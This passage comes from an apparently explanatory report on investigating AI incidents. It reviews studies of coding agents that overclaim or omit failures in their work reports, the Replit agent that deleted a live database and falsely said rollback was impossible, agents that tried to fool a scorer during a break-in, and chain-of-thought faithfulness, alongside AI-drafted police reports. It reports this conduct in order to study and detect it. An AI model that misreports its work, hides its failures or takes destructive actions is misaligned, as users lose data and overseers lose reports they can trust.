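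METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, all of which went into the analysis. It is hard to see this as a bribe, since METR could not spend it on anything else. A larger worry is that METR needs companies to give it access again. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The admission makes them easier to trust on the facts they reported, but it is also a reason to doubt that they were entirely free in choosing what to emphasise.

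The outside investigators defend the arrangement as an "excellent precedent". OpenAI had no obligation to show them anything, but it gave them more than a thousand transcripts, with the agents' reasoning intact, while its own investigation was still running. Nobody outside the company could have obtained the transcripts any other way. Their findings also contradicted OpenAI's July explanation of the motive, which is some evidence that the investigators were not simply repeating what the company had told them.

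OpenAI's own report, published on the same day as the outside report, omits the prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The outside report only outlines the instructions, but it establishes that they told the agents to use one specific flaw and no other approach. This supports OpenAI's claim that it had not intended the attack, and the claim is more credible because people outside the company have seen the evidence for it.

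#### What critics want instead

Critics don't dispute most of these findings, but they object that the company under investigation set the terms. They have raised the same objection to the agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026 with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they may talk to. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons that include security and intellectual property. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and METR said in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and systems comparable to an employee's. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed that month.

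OpenAI describes the same agreements more favourably. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. If METR gets these, it will have considerably more access than it had in August, so the precedent may have helped. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which gives it an interest of its own.

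Evaluators' financial ties are also disputed. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside the company, and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture's position looks much worse than that of METR, whose free credits seem minor.

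Air-accident investigation is a stronger model. The NTSB, which investigated Flight 587, is funded by Congress, can subpoena records and decides for itself what to examine. Airlines and manufacturers still lend it specialists to help gather facts, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but the NTSB's own staff write the analysis. An investigator can therefore accept a company's help without letting the company decide what gets examined.

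METR has no comparable powers, and a government could take years to create a body that does. In the meantime, a court can compel some evidence. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that its attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the state has an interest in winning its case, but it can ask a judge to order the company to produce documents that no voluntary agreement covers.

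OpenAI could also have let the August investigators ask about people as well as agents. The investigators had no mandate to find out why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27, or whom they told about the message board. The staff might misremember or defend themselves, but an investigator could compare their answers with the messages they sent that day, if OpenAI has kept those messages.

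## Whether an AI agent's report of its own work can be believed

An investigator can question an AI agent as well as the staff who watched it. The agent has usually reported on its work before anyone asks. In the invented incident, it wrote "cleanup complete, no data affected". A manager who has to answer a customer will want to know how far to trust that report.

Agents produce three kinds of self-report: the closing summary, the chain of thought, and a later explanation when somebody asks what they did or why. These go wrong for different reasons, so they are better treated as separate sources.

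A language model writes by repeatedly choosing what comes next, based on the text it already has. For a closing summary, that text normally includes the user's request, the agent's plan and the results of its commands, but nothing in the process forces the summary to agree with those results. Tasks like this usually end with an announcement of success, so a model can write one whatever its commands returned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that an agent's plan, running commentary and summary are all generated text.

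A chain of thought can leave out whatever actually drove the answer, because a model does much of its computation without writing it down.

The later explanation most resembles testimony, but a person asked about a past event has at least some memory of it, while a model generates new text from whatever is in its context, including the question and the questioner's tone. If compaction has removed the deletion from the session, the model can still produce a fluent account of why it deleted the table. Even with the whole transcript, it may have little more to go on than an outsider reading it, because the transcript shows the command but not the computation that led to it.

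### Claims of work the agent did not do

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The files were short enough for every model to take in. The researchers asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review, and nothing in the instructions encouraged them to hide anything.

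The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading. About two thirds of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the rest did not mention the missed files.

The rate ranged from 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, so it would rank as the most honest if only false statements were counted. But it did not mention the gap in another 66%.

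The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew that the files needed further review.

The same reports were fairly reliable about what the agents had found. When an agent had seen all the lines that revealed a defect, its report mentioned the defect 83.2% of the time. The claim "I found a duplicate table" therefore deserves more trust than the claim "I checked every table".

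These rates come from tasks designed to be demanding. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. An agent that fixes one line of code is probably much less likely to misreport what it did.

Agents also produce many unreliable reports in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took a random sample from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers had agreed to record. They compared 435 work reports with the records of the work. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or was not supported by them, though some of the unsupported claims may have been true.

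The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated how well the work had gone, often after the agent had done some real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to a code repository and reported "Done". It had sent the work to the wrong repository, so the user's proposed change still had the problem. Another agent reported a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on named the previous version. A reviewer could have confirmed that the tests had passed, or that the service was healthy, and still missed that the agent's report was false.

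In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for agent misbehaviour that a developer had corrected or objected to. They kept 16,118 episodes. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of them. Typically, the agent said that something worked and the developer replied that it did not.

A developer who believes a false report has no reason to object to it, so this method misses the false reports that developers believe. These may also be the most serious ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about different ways agents can fail them. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

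Tang and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting became a larger share of these episodes over time, even as episodes became rarer overall. This is weaker evidence of a worsening problem than it sounds, because the increase is not statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions alone. Misreporting makes up a larger share of the episodes in command-line sessions, and those sessions were concentrated in the later months, which could account for much of the rise.

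### What agents leave out

A summary can also mislead by omission, but it has to leave out most of what happened to be short enough to read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' plans, reports and logs in SWE-chat. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

That figure mostly measures how short the reports are. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions could cover at most 7% of them. A claim such as "Updated all twelve files" would count as covering only one action.

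When an agent had followed its plan, the order of the steps in its report tended to match the log. More worryingly, they found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). Suppose an agent plans to back up a table, delete it and check the result, but skips the backup. Its summary may still read as if it had done all three. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it can't show that any particular sentence was false.

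The researchers also had an AI judge check the agent's claims against the logs, and it found no support for 35.3% of them. This does not confirm the 37.24% in the other study, which is a share of reports rather than claims, and the judge was also unreliable. When the researchers coded 99 of its harder cases by hand, they agreed with it on only 56%. In most of the disagreements, the judge had given the agent credit that the researchers would not. They published the 35.3% figure but drew no conclusion from it.

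Omissions matter most when they conceal a security incident. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave agents a routine data task in a folder containing a planted file that could run hidden code without the agent intending it. The code ran in 62 trials. In 46 of those trials, agents had written something showing they were aware of the risk, but only 13 final reports mentioned it.

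Three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, but a monitor outside the agents' control had recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials. The numbers are small, but they show that a report can disclose a problem and still be wrong about whether it did harm.

### Why the rates can't be compared

The table shows what each percentage is a percentage of.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
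|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reports that claimed a complete review or hid the gap | Test runs in which the agent missed a file | 80.4% |
| Yang, Lu and colleagues | Reports that did not mention the security problem | Test trials in which the hidden code ran | 79% |
| Yang, He and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | Randomly sampled reports of real work | 37.24% |
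| Tang and colleagues | Episodes involving an inaccurate self-report | Episodes in which a developer objected | 22.58% |

Changing what goes in the third column can change the result a lot. If Smyth and colleagues had divided by all their runs instead of only the incomplete ones, their result would have been 54.6% instead of 80.4%. The studies also judge different things. A report that leaves out a security problem might contain no false or unsupported claims.

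The studies of real work are not independent of each other either. Two drew entirely on SWE-chat, and more than a quarter of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study came from it. The studies therefore only partly corroborate each other's finding that misreporting is common, and that finding mostly concerns developers willing to make their sessions public.

To estimate the probability that "no data affected" is false, a company would have to check a random sample of its own agents' reports against its logs, because none of these percentages measures that probability.

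### The Replit confession

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database and then wrongly told its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. According to The Stack, he seemed to believe the agent, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces an article, based on an interview with Replit's chief executive, that credits Replit with the recovery. Either way, the agent's statement was false and could have caused further damage, since a customer who believes that data is gone may stop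 trying to get it back.

The published messages don't show whether the agent had tried a rollback and failed or had never looked into one, so it's unclear whether this was an honest error.

When Lemkin pressed the agent, it replied that it "made a catastrophic error in judgment", "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission", according to Tom's Hardware. SFist (2025) repeated the claim that it panicked. Tom's Hardware presented these statements as an admission, even though it had just described the agent as apparently dishonest.

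Parts of the agent's confession are useful because they can be checked. A reviewer can look for the database commands in the log, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, separately confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. But no record could confirm that the agent "panicked". It wrote that word afterwards, in reply to an upset customer, and a model trained on many human apologies could write the same word whatever had led to the deletion.

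A reviewer can easily test an explanation like this by giving the bare facts to a fresh session that had no part in the incident and asking it to explain the deletion as if it had been responsible. If the fresh session also writes that it panicked, the original agent's explanation probably contains no information about this deletion.

An incident report that gave "agent panicked" as the cause would also not help prevent another deletion. Masad's remedies included separating customers' test databases from their live ones, improving rollback, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These would help whether or not anything like panic had occurred.

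### Whether a chain of thought gives the real reasons

A reviewer who distrusts explanations given afterwards may prefer the chain of thought, which the model wrote before it acted. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually test this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model answers C only when it sees the note, the note influenced the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

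Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran this test with several kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Other researchers alter the model's reasoning itself. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model was probably not relying on that step.

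Results vary with the kind of influence. In *Lie to Me*, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time, perhaps because a model has to argue against a harmful hint but can use a helpful one without comment. Somebody who tested only harmful hints would have concluded that the model almost always disclosed what influenced its reasoning.

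Some of the newest work tries to go beyond hints. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) looks for unfaithful reasoning in the model's computation instead of relying on the text alone. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures efficiency alongside faithfulness, which is reasonable because a long chain can contain steps that contribute nothing to the answer. After an incident, most reviewers would find it hard to use methods that examine a model's computation, since companies seldom give customers that access to their commercial models.

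Many reviewers don't have the full chain of thought. In SWE-chat, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning text in only 11.5% of sessions, with a median length of 40 characters. They think these were summaries of the reasoning. A final answer can also leave out information that was in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines cases where open-weight models' reasoning and final answers diverge, as they did when agents noticed the planted file and then left it out of their reports.

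Researchers at METR argued in 2025 that chains of thought may still be highly informative even when they fail tests like these. A model can pick answer C without writing anything down, but planning a break-in lasting several days without writing anything down would be much harder. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident learned from the agents' chains of thought and messages that the agents were trying to fool a scorer.

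The contents of a chain of thought are therefore better evidence than its omissions. If the agent in the invented incident had written "this will delete the customer records" before running the command, its later claim that no data was affected would be very hard to excuse. If its reasoning never mentioned customer records, the agent might still have processed the warning.

### Training models to report their own misbehaviour

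People who think self-reports can become trustworthy blame false reports on the way companies train models. During training, a grader scores the model's work, and the model learns to do whatever scores well. A grader that can't see everything the agent did may score a confident report of success higher than an honest report of a gap. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results but did not test it. They also note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders rewarding attempts that looked successful.

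OpenAI's "confessions" method tries to remove the penalty for honesty. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes it as a proof of concept. After its normal answer, the model writes a second text about whether it broke any rules or cut corners. Boaz Barak and three OpenAI colleagues, quoted in Willison (2026), explain that this confession is rewarded only for honesty. They compare it to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for the original bad behaviour.

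Suppose an agent earns one point for a task by cheating. If it admits this in its ordinary report, the grader takes the point away, so training teaches it to hide the cheating. If it instead admits the cheating in a separate confession, it keeps the point and earns a second one, which it wouldn't get by hiding the cheating.

This depends on someone being able to tell an honest confession from a dishonest one. An agent that hid its cheating well enough to fool the grader of the task might also fool the grader of the confession. Barak and his colleagues argue that the honesty reward is harder to cheat than the normal one, but they only hypothesise that it will make confessions as honest as possible.

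Even an honest confession can include only what the model has detected. The Gemini agent that lost a user's files apparently didn't detect that its command had failed, so it might have had nothing to confess. The confession is also separate from the ordinary summary, so it doesn't help a customer who receives only the summary.

OpenAI had earlier tried a more direct remedy for o3's false claims, training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after this change, and 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were still misleading. The figure for the three Claude models works out at 73%.

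This doesn't prove that the training had no effect, because the researchers did not test an OpenAI model from before the change. The training may have taught models to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they stopped halfway through a tedious one. Companies should be wary of assuming that honesty learned on one kind of task will carry over to another.

More thorough work did not solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to share the review with subagents, which are other agents that do part of the task. More of the reviews then covered every file, but between 83% and 100% of those that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

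Another approach is to intervene while the agent is working. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical detector on the internal activity of three small open models. When the detector estimates a high risk of a false report, the software tells the agent to recheck its evidence and disclose any failure. This reduced false claims of completion by 40.6% on average.

The result is encouraging, but more than half of the false claims remained. The detector may also have been partly recognising failed tasks rather than dishonesty, because all the false reports in its training data came from tasks that the researchers had made impossible, for instance by removing a file. Detecting failed tasks would still help to decide when to ask an agent to check its report, but it would not help much with an agent that skips files it could have read.

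### Using a self-report as a lead

The agent's sentence in the invented incident contains two claims that need different checks. "Cleanup complete" is about an action, so a reviewer can look for the commands that carried it out. "No data affected" is about the outcome, so the reviewer needs to find the step in which the agent checked it, such as a count of the customer records before and after. Without such a check, the claim is a guess, even if it turns out to be right. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an agent that had reported "All tests pass" when its log contained only searches through the test files.

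Yang, He and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in an agent's report with the transcript. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The researchers scored both methods against their own annotations, so the results might be less impressive elsewhere. Because the detector misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, it is useful for deciding what to check first but can't establish that a report is accurate.

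Reviewers should look into an agent's unprompted admission before its reassurances, because training may well favour claims of success. An admission is harder to interpret once somebody has accused the agent. Reviewers should therefore save the transcript and logs, then ask an open question such as "What did you do to the customer table?" before mentioning any suspicion.

If the agent says it found the database credential in an old configuration file, the reviewer can check whether the credential is there and whether the transcript shows the agent reading the file. That claim may be worth checking even if the agent made up its reason for using the credential.

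## Whether AI can write accurate reports about what others did

A company that distrusts an agent's account of its own work can have a separate AI system write the incident report from logs, chat messages and recorded calls. This system had no part in the incident, but it can still misread the records or leave things out, as the agents that analysed the Hugging Face transcripts did.

Police departments have already tried something similar, using software that several companies sell to draft reports from body-camera footage. A police report is often the only official account of an event, and prosecutors, defence lawyers and courts all use it.

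### How software turns a recording into a report

The best-known AI product for writing police reports is Draft One, made by Axon, which dominates the American market for police body cameras. According to a white paper by the ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties group that opposes AI-written police reports, the officer selects a video file and the software transcribes its audio. A language model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4, then turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual format of a police report.

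According to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), the software's draft contains prompts for missing details, such as what a suspect looked like, and the officer has to fill in or delete each one. The officer then edits the text, pastes it into the department's database and submits it to a supervisor.

The four errors below come from an invented traffic stop, in which an officer finds a small bag in a car with two people in it.

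| Error | What happened | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | The driver says "I didn't know it was there" over the noise of the police radio | The driver said he did know it was there |
| Wrong speaker | The passenger says "It's mine" | The driver said the bag was his |
| Filled gap | Nobody mentions where the bag was | "I located the bag under the driver's seat" |
| Lost doubt | The officer says "Could be meth, maybe" | "The bag contained methamphetamine" |

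Each sentence in the right-hand column would look normal in a police report, but together they incriminate the wrong person. The first two errors come from the software's transcription of the audio and labelling of the speakers. The other two come from the language model's narrative, because police reports usually give a location and state things without qualification. Draft One's prompts should prevent the model from filling some gaps, if it detects that something is missing.

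Speech recognition can also add words that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of transcriptions by OpenAI's Whisper contained whole invented phrases or sentences, more often when the speaker paused a lot. The tests used a 2023 version, and newer software may do better.

Draft One doesn't use the video. To make up for this, some officers narrate events aloud as they happen, a practice described by the COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports local police. Narration fills some gaps, but it also lets an officer influence the report during the event. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at somebody who is lying still, the transcript will suggest that the person resisted. Code Four, a cheaper rival, also uses the video, which might show where the bag was. But a law professor quoted in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy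 of these reports’* (Lauer, 2025) points out that AI programs can describe the same facial expression very differently.

### The officer who became a frog

One well-known error in an AI-written police report was easy to spot. In December 2025, FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that software had written that a Heber City officer turned into a frog, because Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. A police sergeant told the station that this was when the department "learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports". Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated the story.

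Park Record has an earlier version of the frog story, which Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council in late October, before his department began its own trial. He had heard it from his son-in-law, who worked for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city. In this version a magic book also granted wishes, and Sever thought the film was something like *Harry Potter*. KSL's *AI revolution* confirms that West Jordan was using AI to write reports. Reports in two cities may have said that an officer became a frog within a couple of months of each other, but more likely one story spread from one city to the other.

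Later accounts added poorly supported details. *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, places the event in Heber City, blames Draft One and treats the frog as part of an official police report. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* also blames Draft One. FOX 13 doesn't say which program wrote the text, and none of these accounts shows that an officer signed it. The original draft might settle the matter, but nobody has published it.

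### ChatGPT and the immigration agent

Draft One at least starts from a recording of the event. Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, described a much weaker method in a footnote to *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025), her opinion on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. She wrote that body-camera video showed an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report narrative from several images and a brief sentence about an encounter.

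This is a particularly bad way to write a use-of-force report. Courts judge whether force was reasonable largely from the officer's perspective at that moment, and a photograph can't show that perspective. ChatGPT could only supply the kind of reason officers usually give. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, told Lauer that the agent was "begging it to make up facts".

Ellis wrote that an agent had used ChatGPT in "at least one instance" and that such use "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1299* goes further, stating that she found multiple AI-assisted reports that conflicted with the video. She found many reports that conflicted with the video, but didn't say which of them, if any, ChatGPT had helped to write.

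In one report, an agent described protesters as "becoming increasingly hostile", while the video showed them standing at least thirty feet away when agents first used force. A person could easily have written that without AI. Ellis also found a senior commander's testimony not credible, so the false accounts in this case can't all have come from AI. The plaintiffs voluntarily ended the case in January 2026, according to Law360's *Chicago Headline Club et al v. Noem et al*, so a trial won't establish how many agents used ChatGPT.

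### Time saved and accuracy

Police departments adopt this software mainly to save time. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), Sever says an officer can finish a report that would have taken an hour in about 10 minutes, and that the AI's reports are better than what officers wrote before. (Heber City is a financial supporter of KPCW.) Axon advertises an 82% time saving for police in Fort Collins, Colorado, but that figure came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*. KQED reports that the same department averaged eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, a saving of 65%.

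Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024, *No man's hand*) ran a randomised trial of AI report writing with 85 participants in the patrol division of the Manchester, New Hampshire, police department. Officers who used the software saved no meaningful time. Adams had expected a saving, and Barter was a lieutenant in the department, so neither had an obvious reason to want this result.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also concluded that Draft One didn't save time. Their deputy chief, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, said officers had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, turned on a setting that inserts obvious errors into each draft, so that deputies have to read closely enough to remove them. According to Park Record, the office thought this check was necessary, but it reduced the time saved, and the office dropped the software. Heber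 City had left the setting off, and Sever said he hadn't known about it.

The Manchester trial tested one product in 2024, so Sever could be right about newer software. His claim still needs a similar trial, since Fort Collins's figures did not predict the result in Manchester.

In a later study of report quality, Adams and other researchers showed 80 reports to 92 police supervisors, who had spent an average of almost 22 years in jobs that included approving reports. Draft One had drafted 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU. The supervisors didn't know which ones, and they guessed no better than chance. They saw no overall difference in quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

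The accuracy result is fairly weak evidence. It measures how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, which may differ from how well they matched the footage. If the two kinds of report were equal, a difference this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. But the supervisors rated six qualities, and with six independent measures, the chance of at least one difference this large would be about one in five. All six differences favoured the officers' own reports, but they aren't independent evidence because the same people gave all six ratings.

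The supervisors' decisions are more worrying, because Sever expects supervisors to catch faulty reports. In this study, they rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which makes sense for software that uses audio but not video, yet they approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

In its own study, Axon (2024) compared 59 reports by officers with 59 from Draft One and reported that Draft One's were better in terminology and coherence. They could still be less accurate, and good prose would then make the errors harder to notice.

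### Why the first draft matters

Suppose a police officer signs a report drafted by AI software. It contains the sentence "I saw him reach for his waistband", but the video shows no such movement. If the software wrote the sentence, the officer failed to check the draft. If the officer added it, he may have seen something outside the camera's view, or he may have lied. A defence lawyer would question him differently in each case, but without the original draft she can't tell who wrote the sentence.

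EFF found that Draft One saved neither the draft nor the edited versions. The text disappeared when the officer closed the window. If an officer generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could check whether they differed. The software does keep a log of its use, but EFF reported that police administrators surveyed by Politico in 2024 couldn't search for the reports that contained AI-written text.

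Axon responds that it designed Draft One to match existing practice, in which police keep only the final, approved report (Ars Technica, *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). But deleting Draft One's draft removes the only evidence of which words came from the software. That problem doesn't arise when an officer throws away a handwritten draft, because he wrote both versions himself.

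When a California police officer uses AI to write a report, the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. This rule, in California's *Penal Code section 13663*, comes from SB 524, which the state enacted on October 10, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The agency must also record who used the software and which footage went into it. The report must name the program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. Utah's SB 180 also requires a disclaimer and a check by the officer, EFF notes, but California's law goes further.

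A reviewer in California can therefore compare the first draft with the signed version and see what changed. A supervisor could also use the drafts to find officers who sign nearly everything unedited. The comparison is less useful if the officer generated a second draft and edited that one, because the first draft is the only one the law clearly requires the agency to keep.

The law would also probably not have covered the immigration agent in Chicago, even if he had been working in California, because it applies to state and local agencies and he worked for the federal government. Its definition of AI also refers to systems that work from camera footage or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover his use of ChatGPT, which he gave a sentence and some photographs.

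### Clinical notes, software failures and incident databases

Doctors use similar software, often called AI scribes, to write up appointments. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes and found that 1.47% contained invented information. At that rate, if inventions occurred independently, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. The software also omitted 3.45% of what it should have included. Some of the researchers worked for a company that sells such software, and the models they tested are now old.

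In remarks published by the ACLU, Adams cites a 2026 study in which AI scribes saved clinicians only about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments and didn't reduce their after-hours work. The clinicians had volunteered, so others might save less.

Incident reports usually need a cause as well as a description. Researchers test whether models can find causes with root-cause benchmarks, in which a model must work out what went wrong from the records of a software failure. OpenRCA, from early 2025, has 335 failures and requires details such as which component failed, when and why. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of them. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is little help in judging current ones. Even a high score would be limited evidence, because a benchmark needs failures with known causes. After a real incident, the recorded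 cause may be an engineer's unchecked first guess, and a model trained on such records could learn to make the same guesses.

AI can also sort reports that people have written. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this. Two experts read the reports on 10 incidents and classified each incident under five schemes, covering matters such as cause and severity of harm. After the experts settled their disagreements, the researchers compared eight language models' classifications with the agreed answers.

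On three of the five schemes, several models with their original instructions agreed with the experts at least as much as the two experts agreed with each other. The models did much worse at assigning risk levels under the EU AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. After the researchers improved the instructions for this scheme, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five.

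The comparison favours the models in two ways. The researchers tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to write them, though MIT plans to hold back new incidents for a proper check. They also compared the experts with each other but the models with the agreed answers, which is an easier standard. Suppose there are two categories and each expert independently picks the right one 80% of the time. Two experts will then agree 68% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). An equally accurate model will match the agreed answers 80% of the time if those answers are correct, so it will look better than the experts when it is only as good.

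The experts also had to judge each incident from its reports alone, so a model could agree with them perfectly about the frog incident and still record the wrong city.

### The case for automation

The best argument for automation is that nobody will otherwise read most of the evidence. The head of Longeye, a company that sells AI for searching police evidence, told Axios that about 70% of investigators say they lack time to review all the digital evidence they collect. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had the same problem with their transcripts.

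Software can also give every report the same format and level of detail, even when the writer is tired. Sever told Park Record that an officer who is ten reports behind may leave things out. One of his sergeants said that Draft One included details he would not have remembered to type.

Some reports would not exist without automation. Hospital staff reported only a small share of the harm that reviewers later found in medical records. Software that searched those records and drafted a short report for each possible case would produce false alarms, but a nurse could dismiss one faster than she could write a report herself. An error in such a draft also does less damage, because the draft is meant to prompt someone to check the records. Longeye's head similarly advises police to use the chatbot to find the right moment in the evidence and then take that moment to court.

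### How a draft can change the memory of the person checking it

All these uses depend on somebody who can recognise a mistake, and reading the draft can make that harder. CREST's *In the misinformation age remember that your memories might be fake news* describes an experiment in which people watched body-camera footage of an officer hitting an unarmed civilian with a baton. They also read the officer's report, which contained many factual errors. When asked about the incident, they often gave answers that matched the report, even though they had seen the video.

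Errors in AI-generated reports can distort what people remember about an incident and how they see it. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* by giving 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report. They told a conference in May 2026 that two safeguards, one of which involved actively reviewing the text, gave only partial protection. An officer probably remembers a real arrest better than a volunteer remembers a summary, but other arrests that week may make the details harder to recall.

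A label like California's lets a defence lawyer know to ask for the first draft, but it may do little to stop a misleading report from influencing readers. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with a total of 1,223 people. A warning about AI made people trust AI-generated information less in general, but it didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article they then read. A disclaimer had no effect either.

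In the invented incident, a fast clock on the chat server could lead an AI system to write, wrongly, that the engineer sent her second request after the deletion. Because the draft would give exact times for both events, she might well conclude, at the end of a night shift, that she had misremembered. She would be better able to object if she had written down or recorded her own account before opening the draft. This would take up some of the time the software was meant to save, but it would give the reviewer an account that the draft couldn't have influenced.

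## How reviewers weigh accounts that conflict

The engineer's account may contradict the log, the agent's summary and the manager's report, even if she wrote it before seeing any draft. Her shift lead will probably give another version. Researchers have not agreed on a method for weighing conflicting accounts when an AI system is involved. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes one and describes the existing literature as fragmented. The order below draws on computer forensics and research on witnesses.

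1. Preserve the records, starting with those that will disappear first.
2. Take each person's account separately.
3. Build one timeline that names the source of every entry.
4. Mark the entries that conflict.
5. Ask what each source could have known, who could have altered it and what its author stood to gain.
6. Look for corroboration.
7. Record what remains unresolved.

### Preserving the records

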